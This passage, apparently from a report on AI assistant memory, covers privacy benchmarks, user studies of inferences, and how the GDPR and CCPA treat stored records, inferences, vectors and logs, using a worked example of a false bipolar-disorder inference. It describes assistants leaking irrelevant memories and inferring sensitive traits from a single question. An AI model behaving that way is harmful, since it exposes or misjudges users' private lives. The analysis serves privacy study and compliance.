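GPT-5 wrote the benchmark's labels and was also one of the models tested, so the results may favour it. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) points out that many of the memories make sense only alongside others, and that the published dataset lacks many of its labels, which makes the results hard to reproduce. Even so, *Privacy Collapse* (2026) used the benchmark to show that further training for helpfulness can make a model worse at withholding details, for example at keeping an inheritance dispute out of a visa application.

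A memory can also be out of place when only the user sees the answer. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 200 questions accompanied by memories from unrelated parts of the user's life. Irrelevant memories affected the median model's answers in 53% of cases, ranging from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3. These rates come from a stress test in which the researchers used an automated search to find cases that made models fail, and counted a failure if any one of three answers was bad. When they swapped the memories at random between cases, failures fell to between a half and a twelfth of their previous level.

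Even a harmless preference can cause trouble when a model applies it in a message to someone else. *BenchPreS*, a benchmark for this problem, found that models that followed users' stored preferences more faithfully were also more likely to apply them where they didn't belong.

### False profiles and how people react to them

A wrong record causes harm when the assistant relies on it. Another 200 *PersistBench* cases tested whether stored beliefs and traits biased answers to questions that needed an objective answer. The median model failed 97.8% of them, again under conditions designed to provoke failure. Switching memory off reduced the failures substantially. Most of these memories described what users believed about themselves or the world, so the test doesn't directly measure the effect of a false diagnosis. But a model whose answers are so easily biased by stored beliefs would probably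 treat R6 as true.

People can spot some of these mistakes if they see what a system has inferred about them. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, built a tool that draws inferences from a person's exported ChatGPT history and shows the messages behind each one. Eighteen regular users rated a total of 215 inferences about themselves. Each user chose about half of the inferences they rated, and the tool added those it ranked as most sensitive.

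The participants rated 77.2% of the inferences as accurate and were mostly comfortable with them, with an average comfort rating of 4.0 out of 5. They reported more interest than distress. Still, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference, and discomfort was greatest when an inference was both intrusive and surprising. Comfort averaged 1.74 for those inferences, compared with 3.17 for inferences that were intrusive but expected.

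Participants were uncomfortable with 15 inferences that they considered accurate, as well as 22 that they considered inaccurate. One mistake occurred when a participant pasted a job description into a chat and the tool treated it as a description of the participant. In another, the tool treated a single request as a habit. Ana's R6 resembles both mistakes, since it is based on one question about somebody else's medicine.

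People's comfort with an inference depended more on who received it than on anything else the researchers asked about. Average comfort was 3.75 when the AI company used the inference to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it and 2.34 when outside tools acted on it. A person who is happy for an assistant to remember something has not necessarily agreed to its use elsewhere.

The participants were all in the United States and knew AI well. People willing to give a research tool their chat history may also be less concerned about inferences than most people are. The tool made its own inferences, which may differ from those that ChatGPT makes and stores.

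### What memory is good for

The memory that creates these risks also has benefits. In MemJoin, answers written without history scored 0.94 out of 3 for helpfulness, and the model refused all or part of the request 53.1% of the time. With retrieved memories, helpfulness rose to between 1.68 and 1.82, and refusals fell to 10.0% or less. Kaneko and colleagues also found that memory made answers more helpful and, especially, more consistent with earlier sessions. Participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study were more comfortable with inferences they found useful.

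The systems also often stayed below the threshold for full disclosure. Even A-Mem, which had the highest disclosure rate in MemJoin's main test, did so in 86% of the cases. But a low disclosure rate can mean that a model makes little use of its memory. Pulipaka and colleagues checked for this with 100 questions that required a stored fact. Irrelevant memories affected GPT-4o's answers in only 13% of the leakage cases, but it failed 53% of the questions that required memory. Claude Opus 4.5 did much better overall, with failure rates of 18% and 2%. The makers of both models have since released newer ones, but the comparison shows that a model can be useful without bringing up everything in its memory.

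Giving the model fewer memories is a crude solution. When the researchers passed on only memories that closely resembled the question, leakage between unrelated subjects stopped, but the failure rate on questions that needed memory rose from 20% to 97%.

Controlling what the assistant says looks more promising. Kaneko and colleagues instructed assistants not to state or assume personal attributes unless the user raised them. With one model, the share of attributes it could infer fell from 56% to 51%, close to the 50% it reached without memory. Both models' answers remained as helpful as before. In MemJoin, a second model that checked answers before release cut full disclosure from 13.9% to zero with A-Mem and from 11.1% to 0.3% with MemGPT. However, the researchers gave this second model an advantage by telling it what each task allowed, which a real product would have to work out for itself.

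Storing less could also help, if a system could tell which conversations matter. Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Personalize-then-Store* that which ones matter depends on the person. A travel question may be a passing thought for one user and part of months of honeymoon planning for another. In their tests on 20 simulated users, skipping sessions of only passing interest left more room for useful memories and improved later answers when the system identified those sessions perfectly. The methods they tried made too many mistakes to gain much.

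## Deciding which records the laws cover and who must answer

Ana never typed the riskiest items in her profile. The system inferred that she has bipolar disorder and wrote a summary that repeats the claim. The GDPR and the CCPA both give people a right to see items like these, as well as what they typed themselves, although the two laws cover them in different ways. Ana has to send her request to the right organisation, which is not always the one whose logo is on the chat window.

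### When information relates to a person

Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has the final say on what EU law means, has interpreted "relating to" broadly.

In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the leading case on what counts as personal data, the CJEU held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them, and that opinions count as well as facts. Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an exam and asked the institute that set it for all the personal data it held on him. The institute withheld his exam script, and Ireland's data protection commissioner took the view that scripts are not generally personal data. The CJEU disagreed because Nowak's answers showed what he knew, the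 institute collected them to evaluate him, and the result could affect his career. The examiner's comments on the answers were also Nowak's personal data for the same reasons.

The comments were also the examiner's personal data, because one piece of information can relate to several people. R3, which records that Rui is staying with Ana, relates to both of them. But the exam questions were not Nowak's personal data. An AI company could similarly argue that its model's standard instructions for writing memories are not a user's personal data, because they are identical for every user.

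A company might cite an earlier case, *YS and Others* (2014), to argue that its inferences are not personal data. Three applicants for Dutch residence permits asked to see the "minute", an internal document in which an official analysed their case. The CJEU held that the facts in the minute about each applicant, such as nationality and religion, were personal data, but that the legal analysis itself was not. The analysis was at most information about how the authority had applied the law, and an applicant could not check it for accuracy and have it corrected, as they could with a date of birth.

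The company would have a weak argument that R6 is its own analysis, because "has bipolar disorder" is a claim about Ana's health that she can check and show to be wrong. That claim is much closer to the examiner's comments than to an official's reading of immigration law. *YS* might protect the general knowledge behind the inference, such as a rule that people who take lithium often have bipolar disorder, since that rule is not about Ana. If the system had saved its reasoning about her question, the parts that mention her would still be personal data.

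R6 can still be personal data even though it is false. The GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, and that right would be pointless if the law didn't cover inaccurate information.

### Records without a name

Companies often file memories under a random user number instead of a name. Under the GDPR, this is pseudonymisation if the company separately stores and protects the information needed to match the number to a person.

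The CJEU examined the practice in a case that arose from the collapse of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had invited shareholders and creditors to comment on its plans and passed 1,104 of their comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Each comment had a random code, and only the SRB could match the codes to names. Some commenters complained that the SRB hadn't told them their comments would go to Deloitte.

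In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the CJEU held that the comments remained personal data for the SRB because it could still identify who wrote them. They might not be personal data for Deloitte, but only if Deloitte could neither undo the protection nor identify the writers some other way, such as by cross-checking the comments against other information. The court also held that a personal opinion relates to its author without any need to examine its content, purpose and effect separately. The case arose under the data protection law for EU institutions, but the court interprets that law's definition of personal data the same way as the GDPR's.

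An AI company with an account database is in the SRB's position, so it must still answer Ana's request after replacing her name with a number. An outside company that receives only the number and the records is closer to Deloitte's position, and whether it holds personal data depends on what the records reveal. Ana's records would usually contain enough detail to single her out in her town, but the outside company would still need a realistic way to look up those details. The CJEU disregards methods of identification that are illegal or would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour.

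Some lawyers think the definition is already too wide. Purtova (2018), in *The law of everything*, warned that almost all information could become personal data as technology gets better at identifying people. That is a serious problem for traffic sensors, for example, where it may be hard to tell whom a reading concerns. It is less of a problem for AI memory, because developers deliberately file each record under a user to personalize the assistant's replies. The definition could change in the current negotiations over the GDPR, although White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that member states want to keep it.

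### Applying the test to Ana's items

R2, "teaches chemistry at a secondary school", is personal data because its content describes Ana and the company can link it to her account. R6 is personal data for the same reason, even though the system wrote it and it is inaccurate. The summary is still personal data when it rewords the records, and it relates to Rui as well as Ana.

The content, purpose and effect of the vector for R6 all link it to Ana, even though vectors look like the hardest case because they are only numbers. The system computed this vector from a statement about Ana and uses it to find that statement, which affects what the assistant tells her. None of the cases above involved vectors, so this conclusion extends the court's test beyond the facts of those cases.

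A vector separated from Ana's account is less clearly personal data. It might no longer be personal data for a holder who could neither connect it to her nor recover the text. But researchers have reconstructed short texts from vectors, so a company shouldn't assume that a vector index is anonymous just because people can't read it.

Logs can contain both personal and non-personal data. "User 48213: retrieved R6 at 16:02" is personal data because it shows what the system did with Ana's record and when, while "Index rebuilt at 03:00, two errors" is not. A single line can also concern both the person who used an agent and the person they asked about. If a secretary at Ana's school used an agent to look up Ana's timetable, the log would contain personal data about both of them. The AEPD notes that logs may also hold data about people whose information the agent had no reason to handle.

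### Sensitive facts that a record only implies

The GDPR's stricter rules for special category data also cover information from which someone can deduce a sensitive fact. The CJEU held this in *OT* (2022), a case about a Lithuanian law that required people who received public funds to declare their interests. The published declarations included details of a person's "spouse, cohabitee or partner", as Inside Privacy explained in *Special category data by inference*. The GDPR does not list a partner's name as special category data, but the name can reveal someone's sexual orientation, which the GDPR does list.

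Two later CJEU judgments are even closer to Ana's situation. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court held that the stricter rules apply whether or not the information revealed is correct. R6 is therefore special category data even though Ana doesn't have bipolar disorder. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the court held that online orders for medicines sold only in pharmacies are health data, even if the customer might be buying for someone else.

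R5 is harder to classify because a question about lithium is weaker evidence of illness than an order. A chemistry teacher might ask about it for a lesson. But the company's own system inferred a diagnosis from the question, so the company could hardly argue that nobody would make that connection. It is safer to treat R5 as health data from the start, first about Ana and then about Rui once she explains. R4 gives only the time of an appointment, so it reveals nothing about health unless another record shows that the appointment is at a clinic.

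### Why the memory counts as profiling

Article 4(4) of the GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as by analysing or predicting their health, interests or behaviour. AI memory evaluates Ana because it draws conclusions such as R6 and uses them to predict what she will find helpful, whereas a database that only stored "teaches chemistry" and repeated it on request would not. OpenAI, for example, says it personalises its services partly by suggesting conversation topics from subjects in a user's memory.

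The profiling label has practical consequences because the right to object in Article 21 expressly extends to profiling where a company relies on its legitimate interests. Article 22 restricts decisions made solely by automated means that have legal effects or affect someone to a similar degree, and not every personalised answer is such a decision. The AEPD gives the example of an agent that selects events for employees based on their declared interests, which Article 22 would not restrict. It probably would restrict an agent's use of R6 to reject Ana's insurance application.

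### How California treats inferences

The CCPA's definition of personal information is similarly broad. It covers information that identifies, relates to or describes a consumer or household, or that someone could reasonably link to one, directly or indirectly. The law's examples include inferences drawn to create a profile reflecting a consumer's preferences, characteristics, behaviour, attitudes or abilities, among other things (California Civil Code, section 1798.140(v)(1)(K)).

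The CCPA's right to know covers information a business has "collected", and a business could argue that it generated its inferences instead of collecting them. Assembly member Kevin Kiley asked California's attorney general whether the right extends to inferences a business makes internally. Bonta and Lee (2022) answered in *Opinion No. 20-303* that it does, unless the business can show that an exception applies. Their main reason was that the right covers information collected *about* the consumer, which is broader than information collected *from* the consumer. The deletion right uses the word "from", so it is less clear whether Californians can have inferences deleted.

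The opinion sets two conditions for an inference to be personal information:

- The business drew it from the kinds of information that the definition lists. These include online activity, purchases, location and even other inferences, and the source can be public or private.
- The business used it to create a profile, which Bonta and Lee take to mean predicting a significant characteristic of the consumer.

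R6 meets both conditions because the system drew it from what Ana typed into an online service and stored it as a trait that would shape later conversations. Bonta and Lee contrast this kind of use with that of a business that works out a customer's nine-digit zip code to deliver a parcel and then deletes the code. An assistant might do the equivalent by guessing from one message that Ana wants a short answer, writing one, and keeping no record of the guess. If the system saved "prefers short answers", it would add a preference to her profile.

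Under the CCPA, an inference can be personal information even if its source isn't. The law's definition of personal information excludes public records such as professional licences. Suppose an assistant found Ana's teaching licence on a government website and inferred that she was close to retirement. If she asked for her personal information, the business could leave out the licence but would have to disclose the inference.

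Businesses had also objected that their inferences might be trade secrets. Bonta and Lee agreed that the law does not force a business to reveal trade secrets, but they distinguished the algorithm from the inferences it produces. A company may be able to keep secret the algorithm that turned R5 into R6 but still have to give Ana the words "has bipolar disorder". The opinion doesn't rule out that an inference could itself be a trade secret, but nobody had given the attorney general a concrete example, and a business making that claim would have to prove it. A business that refused a request on these grounds would also have to tell the consumer why, and calling the information "proprietary" would not be enough.

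An attorney general's opinion does not bind the courts, although they usually give it weight. This one was written before the CPRA amendments took effect in 2023, but Bonta and Lee considered them and concluded that they would not change the answer. The opinion's paragraph references and its thresholds for covered businesses are out of date, and the current law has the correct ones.

### "Abstract digital formats" and the dispute over AI models

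In September 2024, California's governor signed Assembly Bill 1008 (AB 1008), which added a list of formats to the CCPA's definition of personal information. Such information can exist in physical formats such as paper and vinyl records, digital formats such as text and video files, and "abstract digital formats" such as compressed or encrypted files, metadata, and AI systems that can output personal information.

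For a memory store, the bill mostly confirms what the general definition already implied. R1 to R6 and the summary are text, and a vector easily fits the idea of an abstract format if the company can link it to Ana. The staff of the California Privacy Protection Agency advised its board to support the bill as a helpful restatement of existing law (Mahoney, 2024, *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*).

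People disagree about whether a language model trained on Ana's chats contains her personal information in its weights. An earlier draft of AB 1008 mentioned model weights, but the final version refers instead to AI "systems" and doesn't define the term, as Francis, Do and Gray pointed out in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, an analysis for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. A system could be the model itself or the whole product around it. An analysis prepared for the state assembly suggested that a company could comply with a deletion request by filtering outputs, among other methods. This points to more concern about what the system tells people than about what the weights contain.

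European regulators and lawyers have had the same argument. In 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that models do not store personal data, because training turns text into abstract mathematical patterns and loses the references to specific people. Francis and colleagues contrast this with the view of David Rosenthal, a technology lawyer, who thinks the answer depends on whether a model's users could realistically extract information about an identifiable person. Later that year, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded that regulators must assess case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. In its view, a model qualifies only if the chance of extracting that data is insignificant.

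The board's approach fits the evidence better than either extreme. Models sometimes reproduce details of real people. Mahoney cites researchers at Indiana University who got ChatGPT's programming interface to output the email addresses of New York Times reporters. But a model doesn't contain a retrievable entry for everyone whose words were in its training data.

A filter could be enough if personal information exists only in the model's output, but if it also exists in the weights, the company might have to alter the model, which is much harder. A filter also requires the company to keep the person's details in order to block them.

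A company shouldn't apply Hamburg's argument about models to the vectors in its memory store, because each vector comes from one text in one user's file, while training mixes text from a vast number of people into one set of weights. The dispute over models therefore doesn't extend to Ana's 14 items, however the courts resolve it.

### Who has to answer

Under the GDPR, the controller must answer a person's request. If two organisations jointly decide why and how to use the data, Article 26 lets the person exercise their rights against either. A processor must help the controller respond. These roles depend on what each company does with the data, so a company that uses the data for its own purposes must answer as a controller, even if its contract describes it as a processor.

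Buying a ready-made agent does not transfer the controller's responsibility to the agent's maker. The AEPD considers the choice of an AI agent one of the controller's own decisions about how to process data. It expects the controller to map where the data goes and document the role of every outside company involved.

The CCPA works in much the same way but adds two conditions. A business has to answer requests only if it meets at least one of the law's tests for revenue or data use. A service provider needs a written contract that limits what it may do with the information. Without one, the law treats it as a third party, and a transfer to it can count as a sale.

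#### A consumer chatbot

This is the simplest arrangement. The company behind the chatbot decides whether to remember people, what to remember and how to use that information, so it is the controller. If it meets one of the CCPA's tests, it is also the business under that law. It may use many suppliers. OpenAI, for example, lists cloud hosting and customer service companies among those that handle data on its instructions. Ana doesn't need to find out who they are, because OpenAI has to collect what they hold.

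If Ana uses a work account from her school, the school is ordinarily the controller for what she types into it, so she should take her request to the school first. The school may also be able to read what she types, because OpenAI says administrators of a business account can access its users' content. If she opened a personal account with her school email address, OpenAI may tell the school that the account exists.

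#### A company's agent built on a provider's API

Suppose a gym chain builds a coaching assistant using an API, the interface through which a model provider sells access to its model. The chain decides to remember members' injuries and training goals, so it is the controller and the model provider is its processor. Ana sends her request to the chain, which has to find out whether the provider's logs contain anything about her.

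The AEPD warns that outside service providers may use the data for unrelated purposes, such as security or retraining their models. These uses can be lawful, but a provider that decides on them generally takes on a second role as controller for those uses and must answer for them.

A Californian member could have nobody to send a CCPA request to. If the gym is too small to be a business under the CCPA, it has no duty to answer. Even a huge provider probably isn't a business for Ana's information if it only follows the gym's instructions, because it doesn't decide why and how to use that information. The GDPR has no revenue threshold, so a member in the EU would not have this problem.

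#### A separate memory vendor

The gym could also pay a specialist company to store the memories. In a very similar case, the AEPD says that an outside service that saves the context of a particular user's interactions is a processor, while one that translates text containing no personal information, and can't link it to a user, has no role under data protection law. The gym would still have to answer Ana's request, and Article 28 requires its contract to oblige the vendor to help.

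The vendor might receive only user numbers and argue, as Deloitte could, that the records aren't personal data in its hands. Whether that argument succeeded would depend on what the gym's members had told the assistant, and memory records tend to describe people closely. Even if it succeeded, the gym can match the numbers to its members, so it would still have to retrieve the records and include them in its search.

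The vendor becomes a controller if it starts making its own decisions about the data, for instance by using the memories to train a product or combining what several client companies know about the same person. It would also be a controller if it sold its service directly to Ana as a personal memory that she could connect to different assistants. She would then send her request for the stored memories to the vendor, and each assistant's provider would answer for any copies it kept for its own purposes.

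#### An agent that someone runs at home

Ana might instead download a model and run an agent on her laptop, with its memory in a local folder. She can open the folder herself, so her own rights of access hardly matter. The more interesting question is whether Rui could make a GDPR request to her.

Rui usually couldn't use the GDPR against Ana, because Article 2(2)(c) exempts individuals who process data for a purely personal or household activity. Keeping notes about a brother's medicine qualifies, and the GDPR's preamble also lists private correspondence. Ana would still be exempt if an agent emailed Rui's doctor for the family.

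But the CJEU reads "purely" strictly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a volunteer in a Swedish parish made web pages about her colleagues that mentioned one woman's injured foot. The court held that the exemption did not apply, because publishing the information online made it accessible to an indefinite number of people. In *Ryneš* (2014), a Czech man whose home had been attacked installed a camera that also filmed the street and the entrance to the house opposite. He wanted to protect his family, but the exemption did not cover him because the camera monitored a public space.

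Both judgments predate AI agents but would apply to some uses of them. Ana's situation would resemble Lindqvist if her agent published a family blog that discussed Rui's illness, and Ryneš if it kept records of passers-by from a doorbell camera facing the pavement. Using the agent to keep notes on her pupils would also fall outside the exemption, because she would be doing it for work.

The exemption also covers only Ana. Under the GDPR's preamble, the law still applies to companies that provide the means for household processing. If her home agent sends prompts to a model in the cloud, the model's provider has duties for the data it receives, including data about Rui. A developer that only supplies software and never receives any data holds nothing to disclose. Under the CCPA, Ana is not a business, since she runs the agent for herself and not for profit.

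### The decision table

The first four rows settle whether the law covers an item, and the last four settle who answers.

| Question | GDPR | CCPA |
|---|---|---|
| Does the item concern someone the holder can identify? | covered if its content, purpose or effect links it to the person | covered if the holder could reasonably link it to a consumer or household; public records are excluded |
| Is it an inference? | covered, right or wrong | covered if the business drew it from the listed kinds of information to create a profile |
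| Is it a summary, vector or log line? | covered while the holder can link it to a person | covered on the same condition, in any format |
| Does it reveal something sensitive, such as an illness? | special category data, even if the record only implies it or is wrong | check California's separate list of sensitive personal information |
| Is it in a consumer chatbot? | the chatbot company answers | the chatbot company answers if it is a business |
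| Is it in a company's agent built on an API? | the company answers, with the provider's help; the provider answers for its own uses | the company answers if it is a business; if not, possibly nobody |
| Is it with a separate memory vendor? | the vendor's customer answers, with the vendor's help; the vendor answers for its own uses | the same, if the customer is a business and the contract limits the vendor's use |
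| Is it in an agent that someone runs at home? | nobody answers while the use is purely private; a cloud provider still has duties | the person running it is not a business; a cloud provider may be |

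## Deciding what the memory may keep

A company doesn't have to find, correct or erase a record it never kept. If Ana's assistant had not saved R6, nobody would have to trace the false diagnosis through a summary, two vectors and the logs. Deciding what to keep also affects later requests, because some GDPR rights depend on the company's legal reason for having the data.

### Three legal bases for remembering someone

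Article 6 of the GDPR requires a legal basis for every use of personal data. The AEPD points out that a company needs no new basis if an agent takes over a clerk's work and uses the same data in the same way. Any additional processing needs a new basis, and keeping a memory after the task ends will usually count as additional. For a consumer assistant, the realistic options are consent, contract and legitimate interests.

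Consent must be free, specific and informed, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Consent suits memory in one respect, because the assistant still works for a user who refuses, only without the personalisation. But a company can't say in advance what its model will infer. Someone who switches memory on to avoid repeating their job title has hardly agreed to let the model infer a medical condition. The AEPD suggests letting people choose by category of data, type of processing and recipient, which makes consent more specific but adds settings that many people will never open.

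The contract basis covers processing that is necessary to perform a contract with the person. The CJEU's 2023 judgment about Meta makes it hard for a company to argue that memory is part of the personalised assistant its users signed up for. The court held that the processing must be objectively indispensable to something integral to the contract, and it doubted that personalised content met that test on a social network that could offer an equivalent service without it. A chatbot that lets users turn memory off has the same problem. The argument is stronger for a product whose whole function is to remember things. Even then, a contract with Ana doesn't cover data about Rui, who isn't a party to it.

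Legitimate interests can cover the data about Rui without the company having to interrupt anyone to ask for consent. The company has to identify its interest clearly, show that the processing is necessary for it, and check that the person's interests and rights don't outweigh it. Many users expect some memory, and the participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study were mostly comfortable with inferences that improved their conversations. The weakness is that the company weighs its own interests against those of people who may not know what it has saved.

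| | Consent | Contract | Legitimate interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the person can stop the processing | withdraw consent | end the contract | object under Article 21; the company must stop unless it has compelling grounds |
| Right to receive the data in a reusable format (Article 20) | yes, for data the person provided | yes, for data the person provided | no |
| Enough for health data | only if explicit | no | no |

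The rights of access and correction apply whichever legal basis the company chooses. Withdrawing consent or objecting can give a person grounds for erasure. For an ordinary fact such as R2, a company could defend relying on either consent or legitimate interests with a visible off switch. Contract is the weakest basis for a general chatbot.

EU governments want to make legitimate interests easier to use. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed a position on changes to EU data protection, privacy and cyber reporting rules. According to noyb's *AI* (2026), a critique by a privacy campaign group, the agreed text would presume an overriding legitimate interest when a company uses personal data "in the context of AI". noyb adds that the text mentions the right to object, but this right would apply anyway. This is an opponent's reading.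 The Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, as White reports, so for now a company has to do the weighing itself.

### Health and other special category data

Article 9 of the GDPR bans the processing of special category data unless an exception applies. For a consumer assistant, the realistic exception is explicit consent, meaning the person clearly states that they agree to this particular use. Turning on a general memory setting probably isn't enough, but agreeing to a separate request to remember health information could be. The exception for data that the person has manifestly made public doesn't cover private chats.

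A company could object that, on this reading, it couldn't answer Ana's question about lithium, since answering also involves health data. The CJEU faced a similar problem with search engines in *GC and Others* (2019). It held that the ban applies to them, but only within their responsibilities and powers, which in practice means when someone asks them to remove a link. Even if a court extended that reasoning to answering a question, it would fit memory badly, because the company's own software selects and saves the fact.

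In the Meta case, the court held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary facts together and can't separate them, the Article 9 ban covers the whole set. Ana's summary blends all six records, so one sentence about bipolar disorder could arguably bring the whole summary under the ban.

### Purpose, amount and time

Article 5 limits what a company may do with data even when it has a legal basis. The company must collect data for specified purposes and not use it in ways incompatible with them. It must also keep no more data than those purposes require, and keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. "Personalisation" is a dangerously broad purpose, because almost any fact might improve some future answer.

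The AEPD gives examples of these limits. An agent that needs to know whether an employee is on an event's guest list could ask the organiser about that one person instead of downloading the whole list. If a customer service agent stores past complaints to handle new ones better, its operator has to consider whether that memory needs to include the customers' personal data. The necessary data can also change from one step to the next. An agent doesn't need the recipient's name to check an email's grammar, and it doesn't need to analyse the text to send it. By the same logic, an assistant planning Ana's chemistry lesson needs R2 but not R5.

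Article 25 applies these limits to default settings. Unless the user changes a setting, the company may process only the data necessary for each specific purpose. This limit covers the amount of data, how long the company keeps it and who can see it. The AEPD warns against a "default memory" of unnecessary data.

Whether Article 25 forbids memory that is on by default depends on how narrowly the company must define its purpose. Memory is mostly unnecessary if the purpose is to answer questions, but some is essential if it is to provide an assistant that knows the user. The article's text doesn't settle whether default memory is allowed, but a default that saves "teaches chemistry" is much easier to defend than one that saves anything a model can deduce.

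### When the GDPR requires an impact assessment

Under Article 35 of the GDPR, a company must assess the impact of processing before starting it if the processing is likely to create a high risk for people. Large-scale processing of special category data is one case in which the law requires an assessment. The AEPD says that using an AI agent doesn't automatically trigger this duty, because it depends on what the agent does. It also says that a company adding an agent to processing it has already assessed should review the assessment.

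A small tool that remembers preferred file formats may not need a data protection impact assessment, but a mass-market chatbot almost certainly does. Health information was common in the memories that Dash and colleagues studied, so a service with millions of users will hold such data on a large scale unless its filters work very well. If the assessment finds a high risk that the company can't reduce, Article 36 of the GDPR requires the company to consult the regulator before it starts processing the data.

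### What California requires instead

The CCPA has no list of legal bases. A business can generally collect personal information without consent if it gives notice and stays within limits that the California Privacy Protection Agency has set out in detail.

A business must give people the notice at collection before or when it collects their information. The notice must list the categories of information, including sensitive ones, and state the purposes, whether the business sells or shares each category, and how long it will keep each one or how it will decide. A link to the top of a long privacy policy doesn't count. A business that gives no notice must not collect the information, and one that wants to add a category must issue a new notice.

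The business must then show that its collection, use and retention are "reasonably necessary and proportionate". The purpose has to match what consumers would reasonably expect. That depends on their relationship with the business, the kind of information, how the business obtained it, how clearly it explained the purpose and whether the involvement of other companies is apparent. In the regulations' example, users of a flashlight app wouldn't expect it to collect their location. The business must also consider the minimum information it needs, the possible harm to consumers, and safeguards such as automatic deletion. If a purpose is neither expected nor compatible with the context, the business needs consent.

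Ana would probably expect an assistant with memory to remember her job, but she would be less likely to expect it to keep a diagnosis inferred from one question about a medicine.

#### The right to limit

Consumers can tell a business to stop using and disclosing their sensitive personal information except for certain permitted purposes. The business must comply within 15 business days, pass the instruction to its service providers and generally wait 12 months before asking the consumer to reconsider. It can't demand the proof of identity it would require for a deletion request.

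The permitted purposes are open to dispute. One is providing a service that an average consumer would expect, and an AI company will say that personalisation qualifies. Another is processing that isn't meant to infer characteristics about someone. The regulations give the example of a website search box, which can use a person's words to find articles about their health condition without concluding anything about them. Answering Ana's lithium question resembles the search box, but R6 is the kind of inference that this exception doesn't cover.

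California's list of sensitive information also includes the contents of emails and texts, unless the business is the intended recipient. Ana's messages to the assistant are addressed to the business, but the emails the assistant reads in a connected mailbox usually aren't. *7 Things to Know Before 2026 CCPA Updates Take Effect*, a summary from the same agency, which now goes by CalPrivacy, adds that information about people under 16 now counts as sensitive. The regulations apply this when the business actually knows a person's age or wilfully disregards it.

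#### Risk assessments

Since 1 January 2026, a business has had to complete a risk assessment before processing sensitive personal information, with narrow exceptions for employers. An AI memory that saves health facts therefore needs one. Other triggers include selling or sharing personal information.

| Situation | Deadline |
|---|---|
| processing that starts now | before it starts |
| processing that began before the rules and continues | 31 December 2027 |
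| summary of assessments made in 2026 and 2027, sent to the agency | 1 April 2028 |
| summary of later assessments | 1 April of the following year |
| update after a material change | within 45 days |
| routine review | at least every three years |

The assessment must weigh the benefits of the processing against its privacy risks, with the stated goal of restricting or prohibiting processing whose risks outweigh its benefits. The business must name the minimum information it needs, the retention periods, the likely harms and the safeguards, and it can't describe its purpose as "to improve our services". A senior executive attests to the assessment under penalty of perjury, and the agency or the attorney general can demand the full report within 30 days. A company that redesigned its memory in 2026 should check whether it has started new processing, because the deadline at the end of 2027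 covers only processing that was already under way.

### Design choices and their costs

Keeping memory off until the user turns it on is the easiest design to defend, but people who never find the setting will get less helpful answers. The AEPD recommends considering an off switch for memory that can also cover individual high-risk tasks. It distinguishes switching memory off from telling the agent to ignore what it remembers, which leaves the data in place.

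Asking users before each save gives them the most control and would have caught R6, but it would be tiresome. The 65 people with memory entries in Dash and colleagues' study had about 32 each on average, so they would have faced at least that many questions each. Asking only about sensitive or inferred facts is a reasonable compromise, although the system can ask about an inference only after making it.

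Category filters, such as Claude's default of not saving health information, avoid the interruption. But they also exclude useful facts, so a person with diabetes would have to mention it every time they wanted a recipe. They also miss facts that don't obviously belong to a filtered category. R4, for example, looks like a calendar entry until another fact connects it to a clinic.

Keeping separate memories for different purposes reduces that danger. The AEPD recommends considering such divisions, which can range from physically separate stores to labels that restrict searches. It also wants organisations to keep their own rules apart from users' memories, so that one person's preferences can't influence decisions where they don't belong. But separation leaves the assistant with less context. If Ana's scheduling memory holds R4 and her teaching memory doesn't, the assistant may plan a parents'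 meeting for Tuesday at 17:00.

Separation matters more when an agent can take actions. The AEPD recommends, as a minimum, the Rule of 2, a security guideline under which an agent shouldn't combine all three of these without supervision: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive information and acting automatically. An unsupervised agent that reads incoming email, remembers Ana's health questions and sends replies automatically would break this rule.

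Expiry dates suit facts that stop being true. R3 is no longer useful once Rui goes home. The AEPD calls for a deadline for each category of data and each component, and for regular clean-ups that remove outdated entries, contradictions and stored passwords. A clean-up might not catch R6, because nothing else in the store contradicts it. Expiry can also delete useful information, as Anand and colleagues found when they audited automatic deletions.

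The AEPD would apply similar restraint to logs when several kinds of processing share a component such as a language model. The component would record where a request came from and what type it was, but not its content. The content would go into a separate log for each purpose. The drawback is that engineers would have to find the right log to investigate a fault.

### Replacing private values before they leave the device

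A company can also avoid receiving some private details. *MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that runs on the user's device and looks for private values in each message. It replaces an email address, for example, with a label such as "EMAIL_1" and stores the real address locally. The cloud service uses the label in its memory and reasoning, and the device puts the address back when the reply arrives.

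The system sorts information into four levels, and users choose how much to hide:

- Level 1: ordinary preferences, which it leaves alone.
- Level 2: details that identify or trace someone, such as a name.
- Level 3: details whose exposure could cause serious harm, including health and financial records.
- Level 4: anything an attacker could use immediately, such as a password.

The researchers built a test from invented conversations, half in Chinese and half in English. They trained their detectors on 160 synthetic users and tested them on another 40. The best detector had an F1 score of 0.860, compared with 0.784 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest general model. On a second dataset, where private details were less frequent, it scored 0.945.

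They then asked three memory systems 615 questions about the test users, hiding levels 2 to 4. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-5.2 judged correct.

| Protection | LangMem | Mem0 | Memobase |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 65.4% | 68.6% | 38.6% |
| labels that show the type, restored on the device | 64.1% | 67.9% | 37.9% |
| generic labels | 58.7% | 63.9% | 33.9% |
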